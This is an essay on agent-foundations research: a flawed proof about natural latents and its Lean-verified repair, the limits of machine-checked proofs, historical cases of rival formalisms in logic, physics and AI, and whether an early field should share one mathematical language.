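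The second step is invalid. The approximation works when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, but the first step only makes both of them small. If we divide 0.02 and 0.0002 by a billion, the first is still 100 times the second. The true divergence is then about 2.2 times the approximation, however small the probabilities are. If one probability is a million times the other, the true divergence is about 6.4 times the approximation.

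Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, describe how they found the mistake. They had started a project at Dovetail to get experience with these proofs, and had planned to try for the bounty until Wentworth and Lorell closed it. Instead, they worked through the published proof to try to improve its constant. They found the bad step after about 20 hours, and spent several more days making sure.

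Wentworth and Lorell had already found similar counterexamples in numerical tests but attributed them to numerical error. One of the two checkers spent a day looking for a fault in the code before suspecting the theorem. It was reasonable to suspect the code first, because the counterexamples put nearly all the probability on one outcome, and one version includes probabilities of about 10^(−91), while standard computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. Harwood and Gillen switched to higher-precision software and then found a bug in it.

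Their first counterexample had a ratio just above 10, so a slightly larger constant might still have worked. They soon found a family of examples in which the ratio grows without limit, which meant no constant could make the resampling step work.

The mathematical language does not seem to have made this error hard to find. The error was in a Taylor expansion, which is standard university calculus, and Harwood and Gillen could restate the conditions in terms of mutual information. For about two months, no one who read the proof had a reason to spend 20 hours on it.

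Wentworth and Lorell initially thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. Their translation guarantee still holds because it doesn't use resampling. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a second proof of the guarantee.

*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) repaired the resampling step by measuring errors with the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is a true distance, so the argument no longer needs the faulty approximation. Each error after resampling is at most five times the sum of the three original errors. But Lorell wasn't sure this was the right way to measure errors. One commenter defended the original measure because it gives how much worse prediction or compression becomes with the wrong model, which should influence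 the concepts that minds adopt. Another commenter asked a language model to write code to search for counterexamples. The search found none, but the commenter had not read the code.

### A proof with a constant of 1,771

Harwood and Gillen tried to prove the original theorem another way. A constant, a copy of X and a copy of Y can always serve as deterministic latents, and the lowest total error among them is the smallest of I(X; Y), H(Y | X) and H(X | Y), which is 0.140 bits in the two-sensor example. The theorem would follow if every stochastic latent had an error of at least some fixed fraction of that minimum.

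A commenter ruled this out with an example. Suppose X and Y are strings of random bits whose first halves match and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but if it has k bits, all three quantities are also k bits. The latent's error is zero, so no fixed fraction can work.

Harwood and Gillen also searched numerically for the worst case. For pairs of binary variables, the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the question in the next year or two.

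The result took seven months. Lorell spent about a month experimenting with language models and in August 2026 published a proof, written in the proof assistant Lean, that the total deterministic error never has to be more than 1,771 times the total stochastic error. Lorell declined to write out the proof in prose and had not checked its internals very carefully, which Lorell called both a drawback and a selling point of using Lean.

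Readers then lowered the constant to 698 and later to 96, the lowest value reported in the discussion under the proof. Another reader published a lower bound of 1.948, so no smaller constant can work. This bound is higher than both Harwood and Gillen's 1.82 and the 1.838 that Lorell had expected from numerical tests, so the numerical searches had evidently missed the worst cases.

The table applies each constant to the hidden bit in the sensor example. The last row shows what a constant function achieves without any theorem.

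| Constant | Guaranteed total error, two sensors | Guaranteed total error, two groups of three sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,771 | 211 bits | 8.5 bits |
| 698 | 83 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 96 | 11 bits | 0.46 bits |
| 1.948 (if it could be reached) | 0.23 bits | 0.009 bits |
| No theorem, constant function | 0.86 bits | 0.995 bits |

The original constant gives no useful information in either case, but a constant of 96 gives a meaningful guarantee for the larger groups. One participant also wants a nearly optimal constant because its proof would be more likely to explain why the theorem is true.

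### What Lean certifies

Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, or even understand the argument. This is especially useful for proofs that language models write. One reader spent about two weeks prompting Anthropic's Fable to prove the same theorem. Fable produced a purported proof, but when the reader asked it to formalize the proof, it found and fixed flaws dozens of times. The reader gave up after another week, unsure how much of the proof was valid.

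Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a university course, calls this the one thing a proof assistant can't guarantee.

In follow-up work on Lorell's theorem, a reader used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observables, looked over the formal definitions, and was happy with them. The proof was supposed to cover ordinary natural latents, which we can recover from any single observable, but the reader then noticed that it covered only weak ones. Lean had accepted it because it was a correct proof of a different theorem. The reader later proved the intended version.

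The version with a constant of 698 had a similar problem. A reader's copy of Claude Opus 5 rebuilt it from scratch and confirmed that the proof was complete, with no use of "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. But the new constant applied to an intermediate quantity, and the main theorems in the files still had a constant of 1,771.

Definitions can also fail in ways that are hard to see. In Lean's standard library, dividing by zero gives zero, and the logarithm of zero is also zero. These conventions are convenient, but they can change the meaning of a textbook formula. Suppose Alice believes that the sensors disagree with probability 0.0198, and Bob believes that they never disagree. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from Alice's distribution to Bob's is infinite, because Bob rules out something that Alice considers possible. If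 somebody typed the usual sum into Lean without handling this case, the infinite term would become zero and the total would be −0.028 bits. A divergence can't be negative, so a theorem about this sum would not be about the divergence. The library has a definition that avoids this problem, but a reader has to check which definition a proof uses.

Experienced people also make mistakes when they write formal statements. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He et al., 2026) reports that researchers found errors in 118 of the 371 problems in ProofNet, a collection of formalized mathematics problems, and in at least 58 of the 672 in PutnamBench, another such collection.

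Software can't yet do this part of the checking reliably. It isn't enough for Lean to prove that two formal statements are equivalent, because any two true statements are equivalent in this sense. By that test, "1 + 1 = 2" would count as a correct formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. A stricter program that allows only simple calculations is right 98% of the time when it labels two statements equivalent, but it recognizes only 48% of equivalent pairs.

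A better safeguard is for two people to formalize the same theorem separately. One commenter had written a formal statement of Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture by hand before Lorell's proof appeared. A small amount of connecting code now derives that statement from Lorell's proof. The commenter also ran the result through comparator, a tool that is harder to trick than Lean's standard check. A misstatement could have survived only if both people had made compatible mistakes.

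The kernel is also software. Release notes published ten days after Lorell's proof (Lean, 2026) describe a correction to the kernel, which now rejects some data type definitions that could previously escape its checks. A gap like this doesn't make any particular proof wrong, but it means a certificate's reliability depends on the program that issued it.

### Checking in the other programs

Referees and proof assistants have examined different parts of the field:

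| Program | Peer review | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Natural latents | The main paper is a preprint, apparently unrefereed | A second proof of the translation guarantee; Lean proofs of the theorem about deterministic latents |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds appeared at COLT 2025, a leading conference on learning theory; a workshop accepted the paper by Aryal and colleagues | Gelb's new versions of some early proofs |
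| Finite factored sets | Apparently none for the original paper | Mayer's more general versions of the main theorem |
| Cartesian frames | Apparently none | Kumar's formalization in HOL |
| Causal models of agents | Richens and Everitt's theorem appeared at ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference | |
| AIXI | Leike and Hutter's paper on bad priors appeared at COLT 2015 | |

The choice of mathematical language affects who can check a result. The programs with refereed papers tend to state their results in terms that an established community already uses. Learning theorists may never have heard of infra-Bayesianism, but they know what a regret bound is and can judge whether a new one improves on earlier work. It is harder to find a conference whose referees already care about factor histories or natural latents. Even so, conference referees have limited time and may not check every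 line of a long appendix.

Alignment theorists have also tried to create their own venue. Iliad, a conference on theoretical alignment, has published proceedings intended to bridge the gap between forum posts and academic papers. Wentworth and Lorell wrote their earlier paper on natural latents for Iliad.

Kumar's work on Cartesian frames suggests that a new formalism can be suitable for machine checking from the start. Frames need only sets and functions, so the definitions are short. Machine checking helps most with special cases that a human reader might skip. For example, Garrabrant's theorem about control and observation requires the environment to have at least one option. Without one, the frame's table has no columns, so any claim about every column is automatically true, and an agent with at least one option both controls and observes everything. A proof of the theorem without this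 condition would not pass a proof assistant.

The early infra-Bayesian proofs are much longer and use more advanced analysis. Gelb has rewritten some of them in more detail for the simpler setting of credal sets. One result is that if some agent can learn a class of hypotheses, then a second agent that is optimal for a prior giving every hypothesis some weight also learns the class. If the second agent kept a fixed amount of regret on one hypothesis, its average regret under the prior would not go to zero. But the first agent's average regret does go to zero, so the second agent would not be optimal.

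Gelb's proof of this result differs from the original, so it is a better check than a paraphrase would be, though Kosoy gave feedback on the draft. Human readers also let pass an error in the rewriting, where one line of a supporting lemma refers to the distance between two interaction histories instead of the time at which they first differ. A careful reader can easily correct this, but a proof assistant would reject the line.

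The main infra-Bayesian theorems and Garrabrant's theorem about factored sets seem to have no Lean or HOL version. There is reason to expect that writing one would reveal mistakes. When researchers used Lean to formalize a basic theorem of learning theory, about learning simple threshold rules from examples, they found errors and many missing details in several published explanations of it.

Other alignment theorists already use Lean. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* covers a protocol in which AI systems argue in front of a judge with limited resources. One file defines the protocol, the honest players and correctness, and another contains the final theorems. A referee can therefore concentrate on a small part of the code and let Lean check the details of the proofs.

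### The judgements that remain

Strangers quickly improved Lorell's theorem, which is the strongest reason to think that machine checking solves the shortage of referees. They could send in shorter or tighter proofs, and nobody had to work through the arguments to know the steps were valid. Min and colleagues make the same point about large collaborations, where people can rely on each other's work without inspecting every detail. If Wentworth and Lorell had been able to formalize their first proof in August 2025, Lean would have rejected the approximation immediately.

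Natural latents were a favourable case, however, because for observables with finitely many values, the definitions need little more than sums and logarithms, which Lean's library already contains. According to Min and colleagues, the main work in a less familiar area is building the definitions and supporting lemmas needed to state the target theorem. In one test on Euclidean geometry, the best automatic method correctly translated 71.4% of the theorem statements, but people had already formalized the definitions and lemmas those statements relied on. No existing method attempts to formalize those itself. An infra-Bayesian library would need definitions of policies, update rules and credal sets over infinite interaction histories, and someone who understood the theory would have to check each one.

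Even a perfect library would not settle whether a theorem is about the right thing. Wentworth and Lorell can't use Lean to decide whether to measure errors by the Kullback–Leibler or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or whether a bound on the sum of the errors is good enough. One commenter asked whether the theorem was so hard to prove because the field lacked an intermediate theory or because the conjecture was unnatural. Lorell had no idea, but hoped that a simpler proof would help.

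Only readers who know what the definitions are for can answer these questions, and they are as scarce as before. Machine checking saves them from verifying long calculations, but language models can also give them more theorems to judge. One person who worked on extending Lorell's result used a great many tokens on the problem while doubting that it was particularly important for the wider study of natural abstractions.

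## What earlier rival formalisms show

Researchers who hope that the formalisms of agent foundations will turn out to be one theory can point to two precedents. In the 1930s, logicians proved that several definitions of computation were equivalent, and mathematicians and physicists reconciled two versions of quantum mechanics. In artificial intelligence, however, one method of reasoning under uncertainty displaced most of its rivals rather than merging with them.

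### Three definitions of computation

An *effective method* is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without any ingenuity, and finish in a finite number of steps. Long multiplication is an example. This informal idea was enough until mathematicians wanted to prove that some problems have no effective method. In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked whether there is an effective method for deciding if any given formula of first-order logic is provable, and they called this the main problem of mathematical logic. Writing down such a method would settle the question, but proving that none exists requires a definition that covers every possible method.

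Logicians soon had three:

- A function is *general recursive* if its values follow from a finite system of equations by substitution and evaluation.
- A function is *λ-definable* if we can calculate its values in Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, where numbers and functions are both expressions and each step substitutes one expression into another.
- A function is *Turing computable* if a machine with a finite table of rules can calculate it by reading and writing symbols on a tape.

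According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Church and Stephen Kleene proved in 1936 that the first two definitions pick out the same functions of positive integers. Turing heard of Church's proposal while preparing his own paper, and quickly proved that his machines compute the same functions too. Such proofs work by simulation. For example, a Turing machine can carry out the substitutions of the lambda calculus, and a lambda expression can imitate each step of a Turing machine. Church and Turing also independently showed that the answer to Hilbert and Ackermann's question is no.

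These proofs did not persuade Kurt Gödel, whose own work had led to the definition of general recursive functions. In 1935, Church reported that Gödel considered λ-definability "thoroughly unsatisfactory" as a definition of effective calculability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* suggests this is probably why Church stated his thesis in terms of recursive functions. Gödel seems to have accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's analysis, and later said nobody who understood the question and Turing's definition could choose a different concept.

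Turing had started from a person doing a calculation. The person can distinguish only finitely many symbols and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. They can see only a limited number of squares of paper at once, shift attention only a limited distance at a time, and change at most one symbol in each elementary step. Turing then showed that a machine can imitate anyone who works within these limits. Readers could check each limit against their own experience of arithmetic.

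Church's argument was more abstract. He treated a calculation as a proof in a logical system and argued that if each step is recursive, the whole calculation is too. Critics objected that he had assumed the important part, that each step is recursive, when someone might one day invent a kind of step that isn't. Church replied to one sceptic that this would require an utterly new principle of logic. Turing's analysis limits what the person doing the calculation can do, so it doesn't rely on a prediction about how logic will develop.

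### What the equivalence left open

People often treat agreement between definitions as strong evidence that they capture the informal idea. The logician Georg Kreisel disagreed and asked what ruled out a systematic error, since equivalent definitions are either all right or all wrong.

Two very different formalisms can agree and still both leave out a function that has an effective method. Logicians introduced the *primitive recursive* functions in 1923, and might have hoped that they included every function with an effective method. A simple programming language computes exactly the same functions if the number of repetitions of each loop must be fixed before the loop starts. But both formalisms leave out a function that Ackermann described in 1928, which a person could calculate by following rules.

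Gödel also considered computability unusual. In 1946, he said it was the first interesting concept about knowledge to have an absolute definition, one that doesn't depend on the choice of formalism. He contrasted it with provability and definability, which logicians had defined only relative to a particular language. Agency might be more like provability than computability, in which case different formalisms would continue to give different answers.

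Equivalent definitions can also differ in how many steps a task takes. Suppose a tape contains all of X's readings for n rounds followed by all of Y's, and we want to know whether the sensors always agreed. A Turing machine with one tape has to keep moving between the two lists, which in the worst case takes a number of steps proportional to n². A machine with a second tape can copy one list onto it and compare the two side by side in a number of steps proportional to n. For a million rounds, the one-tape machine is slower by a factor of very roughly a million. This difference doesn't affect the equivalence proofs, but it would matter to Kosoy, whose theory starts from agents' limited computing power.

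Turing's and Church's formalisms were equivalent but not interchangeable in practice. Turing's included a universal machine that can run any other machine's program, which is a basic model of the modern computer. Church's thesis did not mention machines, though his lambda calculus later became a foundation for programming languages such as Haskell.

### Matrices and waves

In 1925, Werner Heisenberg, Max Born, Pascual Jordan and Paul Dirac developed *matrix mechanics*, which represents quantities such as position and momentum as infinite tables of numbers. The rows and columns correspond to an atom's energy levels. Early in 1926, Erwin Schrödinger published *wave mechanics*, which describes an electron with a wave that satisfies a differential equation. The equation has acceptable solutions only for certain energies.

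When an atom drops from one energy level to another, it emits light whose frequency depends on the difference between the levels. Physicists could therefore test both theories against the measured spectrum of hydrogen. The theories also agreed with each other where they departed from the older quantum theory. For an oscillator with frequency ν, they gave energies of ½hν, 1½hν, 2½hν and so on, where h is Planck's constant, whereas the older theory gave whole multiples of hν. Schrödinger found this agreement very strange because the two theories had such different starting points and methods.

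In March 1926, he gave a recipe for turning waves into matrices. In one dimension, he represented the position q by multiplication by q and the momentum p by the operation −iħ d/dq, where ħ is h/2π. These operations satisfy the basic rule of matrix mechanics:

pq − qp = −iħ

He then took a family of waves u₁, u₂, … from which one can build all the others. For any quantity F, the entry in row j and column k of its matrix is

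F_jk = ∫ u_j*(q) · [F u_k](q) dq

If the u's are solutions of Schrödinger's equation, the resulting matrices satisfy the equations of motion of matrix mechanics, and the energy matrix has the energy levels on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For example, the position integral for the oscillator's two lowest states is 0.707 in suitable units, the same as the corresponding entry in Heisenberg's matrix.

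Textbooks usually present this as a proof that the theories were equivalent. Muller (1997), in *The Equivalence Myth of Quantum Mechanics*, argues that it was not one and could not have been, because the theories of March 1926 were different:

- Schrödinger believed that an electron's charge was spread through space, so a detector that covered part of that space should register a fraction of the charge. Matrix mechanics gave no reason to expect anything except a whole charge.
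- Matrix mechanics had no way to describe the state of an atom or a region of space.
- Wave mechanics had no equation for change over time until June 1926.

Schrödinger also claimed that the matrices determine the waves, which he needed to translate from matrices back to waves. Muller objects that the mathematical result Schrödinger relied on applies only to positive, real-valued waves, and that some of Schrödinger's own solutions take negative or complex values. Muller adds that the theories shared little experimental evidence. Both could account for exactly four measured frequencies of hydrogen light, and an older model of the atom still explained more.

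John von Neumann's work, completed in 1932, made it possible to fully prove that wave mechanics and matrix mechanics are equivalent. He treated the theories as two descriptions of a *Hilbert space*, a space of vectors that can have infinitely many dimensions. We can describe a vector by a wave or by a list of numbers for how much of each basic wave it contains, much as we can describe a chord by its sound wave or by the loudness of each note. Converting waves to lists preserves lengths and angles, so physicists calculate the same probabilities either way.

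By then, however, both theories had changed. Matrix mechanics had acquired states, and wave mechanics had replaced its clouds of charge with probabilities. Both final versions are special cases of von Neumann's theory, which also covers quantities such as spin that neither contains. On this account, physicists made the two theories the same by revising them, rather than discovering that two finished theories had been the same all along.

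In *Why were two theories (Matrix Mechanics and Wave Mechanics) deemed logically distinct*, the philosopher Slobodan Perovic replies that Muller holds Schrödinger to the wrong standard. Schrödinger had noticed that his equation gave the same energy levels as Niels Bohr's model of the atom, and he wanted to know whether matrix mechanics agreed with both. For that purpose, it was enough to build matrices from waves. Perovic regards building waves from matrices as a secondary issue that Schrödinger only sketched. He also doubts that anyone in 1926 believed the two theories made all the same predictions, since physicists were still running experiments to decide between the theories' pictures of the atom.

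Muller and Perovic agree that Schrödinger did not prove a complete equivalence. They disagree about whether he was trying to, and whether physicists were unreasonable to build on what he had shown. Perovic's reading seems more natural given how physicists used the result. All of them, including the founders of matrix mechanics, soon adopted Schrödinger's equation because it was much easier to solve than a problem about infinite matrices. A one-way translation for a limited set of problems was already useful six years before von Neumann finished his theory.

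Even the final equivalence of the two formalisms did not settle what the mathematics describes. The conference talk *Wave mechanics versus matrix mechanics* points out that wave mechanics suggests wave functions are real things, while matrix mechanics suggests they only summarize probabilities.

### A rivalry that ended without a proof

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers built *expert systems*, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. The rules were uncertain, and researchers disagreed about how to calculate with them. Alessandro Saffiotti's 1987 paper *An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty* reviewed the competing methods and the debate around each.

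*Certainty factors* came from MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections. A certainty factor runs from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When evidence supports a hypothesis, the original definition measures the share of the initial doubt that the evidence removes. In the two-sensor example, a reading of 1 from X reduces the probability that the hidden bit is 0 from 0.5 to 0.01, so its certainty factor is 0.98. Two supporting factors a and b combine to give

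a + b − ab

If Y also reads 1, the combined factor is 0.9996. Bayes' rule gives 0.9998 on the same scale, so the method works well here. But if the second reading comes from a screen that just repeats X, the formula still gives 0.9996, which corresponds to one chance in 5,000 that the bit is 0. The true chance is still one in 100, because the second screen adds no evidence. An expert could write a special rule for this case, but the formula doesn't account for how the two readings are related.

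*Dempster–Shafer theory* lets some weight remain uncommitted. Suppose we treat each sensor as working 98% of the time and otherwise reading 0 or 1 at random, which again makes it wrong 1% of the time. A reading of 1 from X puts 0.98 on "the bit is 1" and leaves 0.02 on "either". If Y then reads 0, the theory's combination rule discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest, which puts 0.495 on each value and leaves 0.010 uncommitted. The rule also requires independent evidence, so it should not be applied to the repeated screen.

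In *fuzzy logic*, a statement such as "this sensor is fairly reliable" can be true to a degree. Its founder, Lotfi Zadeh, argued in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI* (1985) that probability theory was not expressive enough to represent vague events and vague probabilities.

*Bayesian networks*, also called belief networks, combine a directed graph with a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents. They handle the repeated screen correctly, because an arrow from X to the screen shows that the screen's reading adds nothing once we know X.

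According to Maize's *When Artificial Intelligence embraced uncertainty*, most commercial expert systems adopted certainty factors after MYCIN. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later described the method's theoretical and practical limits and concluded that belief networks overcome many of them. Shortliffe, who had developed MYCIN and helped invent certainty factors, was now recommending a competing method. Belief networks, also called Bayesian networks, became the dominant method in AI, but nobody had shown that the other methods were equivalent to them.

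The researchers did not agree on what counted as a right answer. Where everyone accepts the probabilities, as with the repeated screen, a method can give a wrong answer. But Zadeh wanted to represent vagueness, and Dempster–Shafer theorists wanted to represent ignorance, so they could reject a test based on known probabilities. The success of Bayesian networks did not refute them either. After X and Y both read 1, Dempster–Shafer theory puts 0.9996 on "the bit is 1" and leaves 0.0004 uncommitted. We can read this as a credal set in which the probability of 1 lies between 0.9996 and 1. Infra-Bayesianism, which builds on credal sets, has revived the question of whether an agent should represent ignorance by a single probability, in a field where Bayesian methods had largely won.

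### What agent foundations could agree on

In the successful cases, rival formalisms could be checked against something independent of both. Logicians agreed that certain functions were calculable before they agreed on a definition of calculability, and physicists could measure a spectrum without deciding what an electron was. If two theories disagreed about such a function or spectrum, at least one needed correction.

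Alex Altair hopes to define agency as convincingly as Turing defined computation. In a dialogue with Elizabeth about how fields acquire their first paradigm, Altair predicts that someone will publish a framework and everyone who reads it will feel that it resolves their confusion. Altair expects success to come this way rather than from explaining experimental data, and says the field has not reached this point.

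Logicians proved Turing's definition of computability equivalent to earlier ones almost immediately, not a few years later as Altair remembers, and this strengthens the comparison with alignment research. Proof that the existing definitions matched was not enough for Gödel, who needed a convincing analysis of what it is to calculate. A translation between infra-Bayesianism and natural latents might likewise leave everyone unsure whether either describes agency.

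Claude Shannon's theory of information is Altair's other model. Shannon derived the formula for entropy from a few plausible requirements, including that uncertainties should add up when we split a choice into stages. For the two sensors, the uncertainty about both readings is 1 bit for X plus 0.14 bits for Y once X is known. Shannon then proved theorems that engineers could use. If someone could choose the hidden bit and send messages through sensor X, they could transmit almost 0.92 bits per reading with as few errors as they liked, but no code could reliably transmit more. An engineer who doubted the definition of entropy could still test a code against this limit.

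Agent foundations has fewer undisputed cases. Most people would agree that a person is an agent and a rock is not, but they may disagree about a thermostat, a bacterium or a market. Garrabrant accepts that a bystander with only one option observes everything, and the field has no agreed list of examples that would show this to be a mistake.

The best policy in a given problem is a poor target because a Bayesian and an infra-Bayesian can disagree about it without either making an error, since they have different standards for a good choice. Theories of natural latents and factored sets don't recommend a policy at all.

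Researchers have had more success translating between formalisms that share a narrower target. Natural latents and condensation both describe what different observers' concepts have in common, and causal graphs and factored spaces both describe which variables must be independent. Researchers have proved translations within both pairs, as the historical cases would lead us to expect.

An impossibility theorem could be a more ambitious target, as it was for Church and Turing. The earlier argument that no agent can learn to avoid a trap hidden in its first guess already applies across several research programs, because it refers only to environments and actions. It holds whether the agent's beliefs are probabilities, credal sets or computer programs. A comparable theorem about, for example, whether an agent will let people correct it would matter more for safety, but researchers would first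 have to agree on what counts as correction without relying on any one research program's definition of an agent.

Trained neural networks could also serve as a shared test case, as hydrogen did for physicists. Researchers could train a network to guess Y's reading while a technician alters the sensors in many different ways. If the network does well under enough alterations, they could check whether its choices reveal the causal graph, as Richens and Everitt's theorem predicts. They could also check whether any activations that mediate between X and Y approximately encode a natural latent, as Wentworth and Lorell's theory predicts. The comparison with hydrogen's spectrum would be closer if two programs predicted the same measurable quantity, but so far they don't seem to, since one of these predictions is about the network's choices and the other is about its activations.

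## Whether an early field is better served by one language or by many

Researchers could share test cases like these and still write in different formalisms. Some theorists think a small field can't sustain so many languages. Others think it is too early to choose one, or that the research programs study different problems and have little need for a common language.

### What separate languages cost

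Cole Wyeth's essay sequence *AIXI Agent foundations* makes the clearest case for a common language. Wyeth argues that the theory of AIXI "should serve as a central paradigm for agent foundations". Critics often say informally that AIXI fails as a model of an agent inside its world. Wyeth wants researchers to state such complaints precisely within the theory, and expects that many of the faults will either be repairable there or not arise in practice. Wyeth and Hutter made one such complaint precise when they proved that joint AIXI can fail to learn a simple rule. Once a complaint is a theorem, anyone who knows the theory can check it and build on it.

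Without a common language, everybody has more to learn. To follow all five programs, a newcomer needs some convex analysis, information theory, causal inference, category theory and computability theory. *Some summaries of agent foundations work* began as an attempt at a comprehensive literature review, which proved too hard, and the unfinished summaries were posted in the hope that somebody else would write the review.

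Separate languages can also hide shared errors. Suppose two teams rely on the same invalid approximation but write it in different notations. If a reader finds the mistake in one proof, it may still go unnoticed in the other.

New formalisms are easy to add. *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* (2025) likens proofs of equivalence between definitions to interfaces, because they let people who think differently use the same mathematical structure. But it then rejects five existing models of an agent, including the utility maximizer, and proposes a new one, the "outcome influencing system".

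### The danger of settling early

Adopting one formalism now would mean adopting its definitions, and few researchers are confident that anyone has the right ones. *Deconfusion*, another page from Dovetail, explains that researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable but haven't yet defined them. Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, would not bet on any current alignment proposal but still thinks the field is making progress, because science often advances by building on unpromising ideas. For example, Copernicus's model of the solar system at first predicted observations less accurately than Ptolemy's.

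*When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes variety in research methods, in approaches to a fixed formulation of a problem, in formulations of the same problem, and in the problems themselves. Different formalisms are different formulations. For instance, Newtonian, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics formulate the same physics in ways that are useful for different tasks.

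The essay's main evidence comes from the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of chemistry. Early nineteenth-century chemists knew that one gram of hydrogen combines with eight grams of oxygen to make water. If water is HO, an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom, and if it is H₂O, sixteen times as much. The chemists could not work out the formula without the atomic weights, or the weights without the formula. Different groups tried to solve this problem by defining atoms through weights, gas volumes, electrolysis, or which atoms could replace one another in a compound. Each system had faults, but each produced facts that the others could not easily have found. By the 1860s chemists had combined several of them and agreed on H₂O. Chang argues that an early consensus would have hindered this progress.

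Variety isn't always necessary, however. The essay also describes how linguists used a single method to reconstruct much of the sound system of Proto-Indo-European, the ancestor of most European languages. It concludes that several formulations are worth having when more than one is reasonably productive. Chemists could judge how productive a system was by the new facts it led to. Every program in agent foundations has produced theorems, but it is much harder to tell which theorems will help make an AI system safe.

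In *Bunk in AF* (2026), the pseudonymous Fernand0 imagines a defender of agent foundations who sees even worthless attempts as a good sign, because they show that people are trying to advance the field. This view is reasonable only if researchers eventually recognize the failures and drop them.

Having many formalisms also doesn't guarantee variety. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* calls for many more uncorrelated approaches, meaning ones that would not all fail for the same reason. AIXI and infra-Bayesianism use different mathematics, but both describe an agent by its interaction history. If that turned out to be the wrong description, both would have the same flaw.

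### Different problems

Wyeth has also made the best case that no single theory is needed. In *We are confused about agency* (2026), he compares agency to biological life. Living things share principles such as evolution and limits such as thermodynamics, but they work through many mechanisms, and no short theory covers them all. Wyeth expects the same of agents with limited computing power, so different paradigms may suit different aspects of agency. AIXI could still be a central paradigm on this view, as long as it isn't the only one.

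On this view, researchers should choose a problem that matters for safety and use whatever mathematics suits it. Wyeth thinks most established agendas already do this. He considers Kosoy and Appel exceptions because they study agency as a whole. He doesn't expect to need a sharp definition of an agent. Asked to classify a list of examples, he counted a worm, a robot arm and the company Amazon as agents, but not evolution by natural selection.

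A comment under *Some summaries of agent foundations work* adds a practical reason to use several formalisms. If engineers build a system as a reinforcement learner, they can base its safeguards on the theory of reinforcement learning, because they designed the system to fit that theory.

Commenters replying to Wyeth dispute the idea that the problems are separate. One thinks that the current paradigm, expected utility maximization, has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better one exists. Another argues that a complete theory of limited agents should become the theory of unlimited ones as the limits are relaxed. Wyeth answers that any such theory would have to meet this condition, but that this is not a reason to think such a theory exists.

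Tsvi, a former alignment researcher, makes a stronger objection. A mind that can modify itself may remove any part that isn't central to it, so a theory of trust or obedience could describe something that soon disappears. To know which parts will last, researchers would have to understand minds in general. If so, theorists who study concepts, decisions and causes separately will eventually need to combine their results.

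Researchers don't all need to combine their results now. Someone who wants to know whether a sensor's reading depends on a hidden bit can use a causal graph without deciding how an agent should handle unknown error rates. Researchers need a common language when a safety argument depends on both answers.

### Models of scientific communities

Philosophers of science have built mathematical models of how much variety a community should have. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher considered scientists who must choose between methods. A method is more likely to succeed when more people work on it, but each extra person usually helps less than the one before.

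Suppose six researchers can each join program A or program B. With n members, A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) and B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ), and the two outcomes are independent.

| Members of A and B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 59% | 0% | 59% |
| 5 and 1 | 58% | 15% | 64% |
| 4 and 2 | 56% | 23% | 66% |
| 3 and 3 | 53% | 26% | 65% |

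The best split is four and two, but if everyone joins the program that is more likely to succeed, all six choose A. Kitcher showed that a desire for credit can improve the division. If the members of a successful program share one unit of credit equally, each of six people in A expects about 0.10 units, while someone who starts B alone expects 0.15. One person therefore moves to B. Nobody follows, because a second member of B would expect slightly less than a member of A.

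This depends on the first person being able to achieve something alone. If B needs three members before it can succeed, perhaps because somebody has to check the proofs, nobody gains by starting it alone, so all six stay in A. An even split would still give a 65% chance of success, but somebody would have to recruit or fund three people at once.

Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) simulates scientists who repeatedly choose between an established method and a new one that is slightly better. They test whichever they currently believe is better, share the results with their neighbours in a network, and update by Bayes' rule. Early results can be misleading, since a method that works 51% of the time has about a 35% chance of succeeding in fewer than half of ten trials. If everyone hears about the same run of bad luck, they may all abandon the better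 method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In Zollman's simulations, groups whose members spoke to only a few others took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better method.

Zollman's later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), illustrates the danger with stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that the idea was right.

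*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, varies the assumptions of the 2007 model and finds that limited communication helps only when learning is especially hard because the group is small, the methods are almost equally good, and each round provides little data. Otherwise, well-connected groups are about as accurate as less connected ones and reach agreement sooner.

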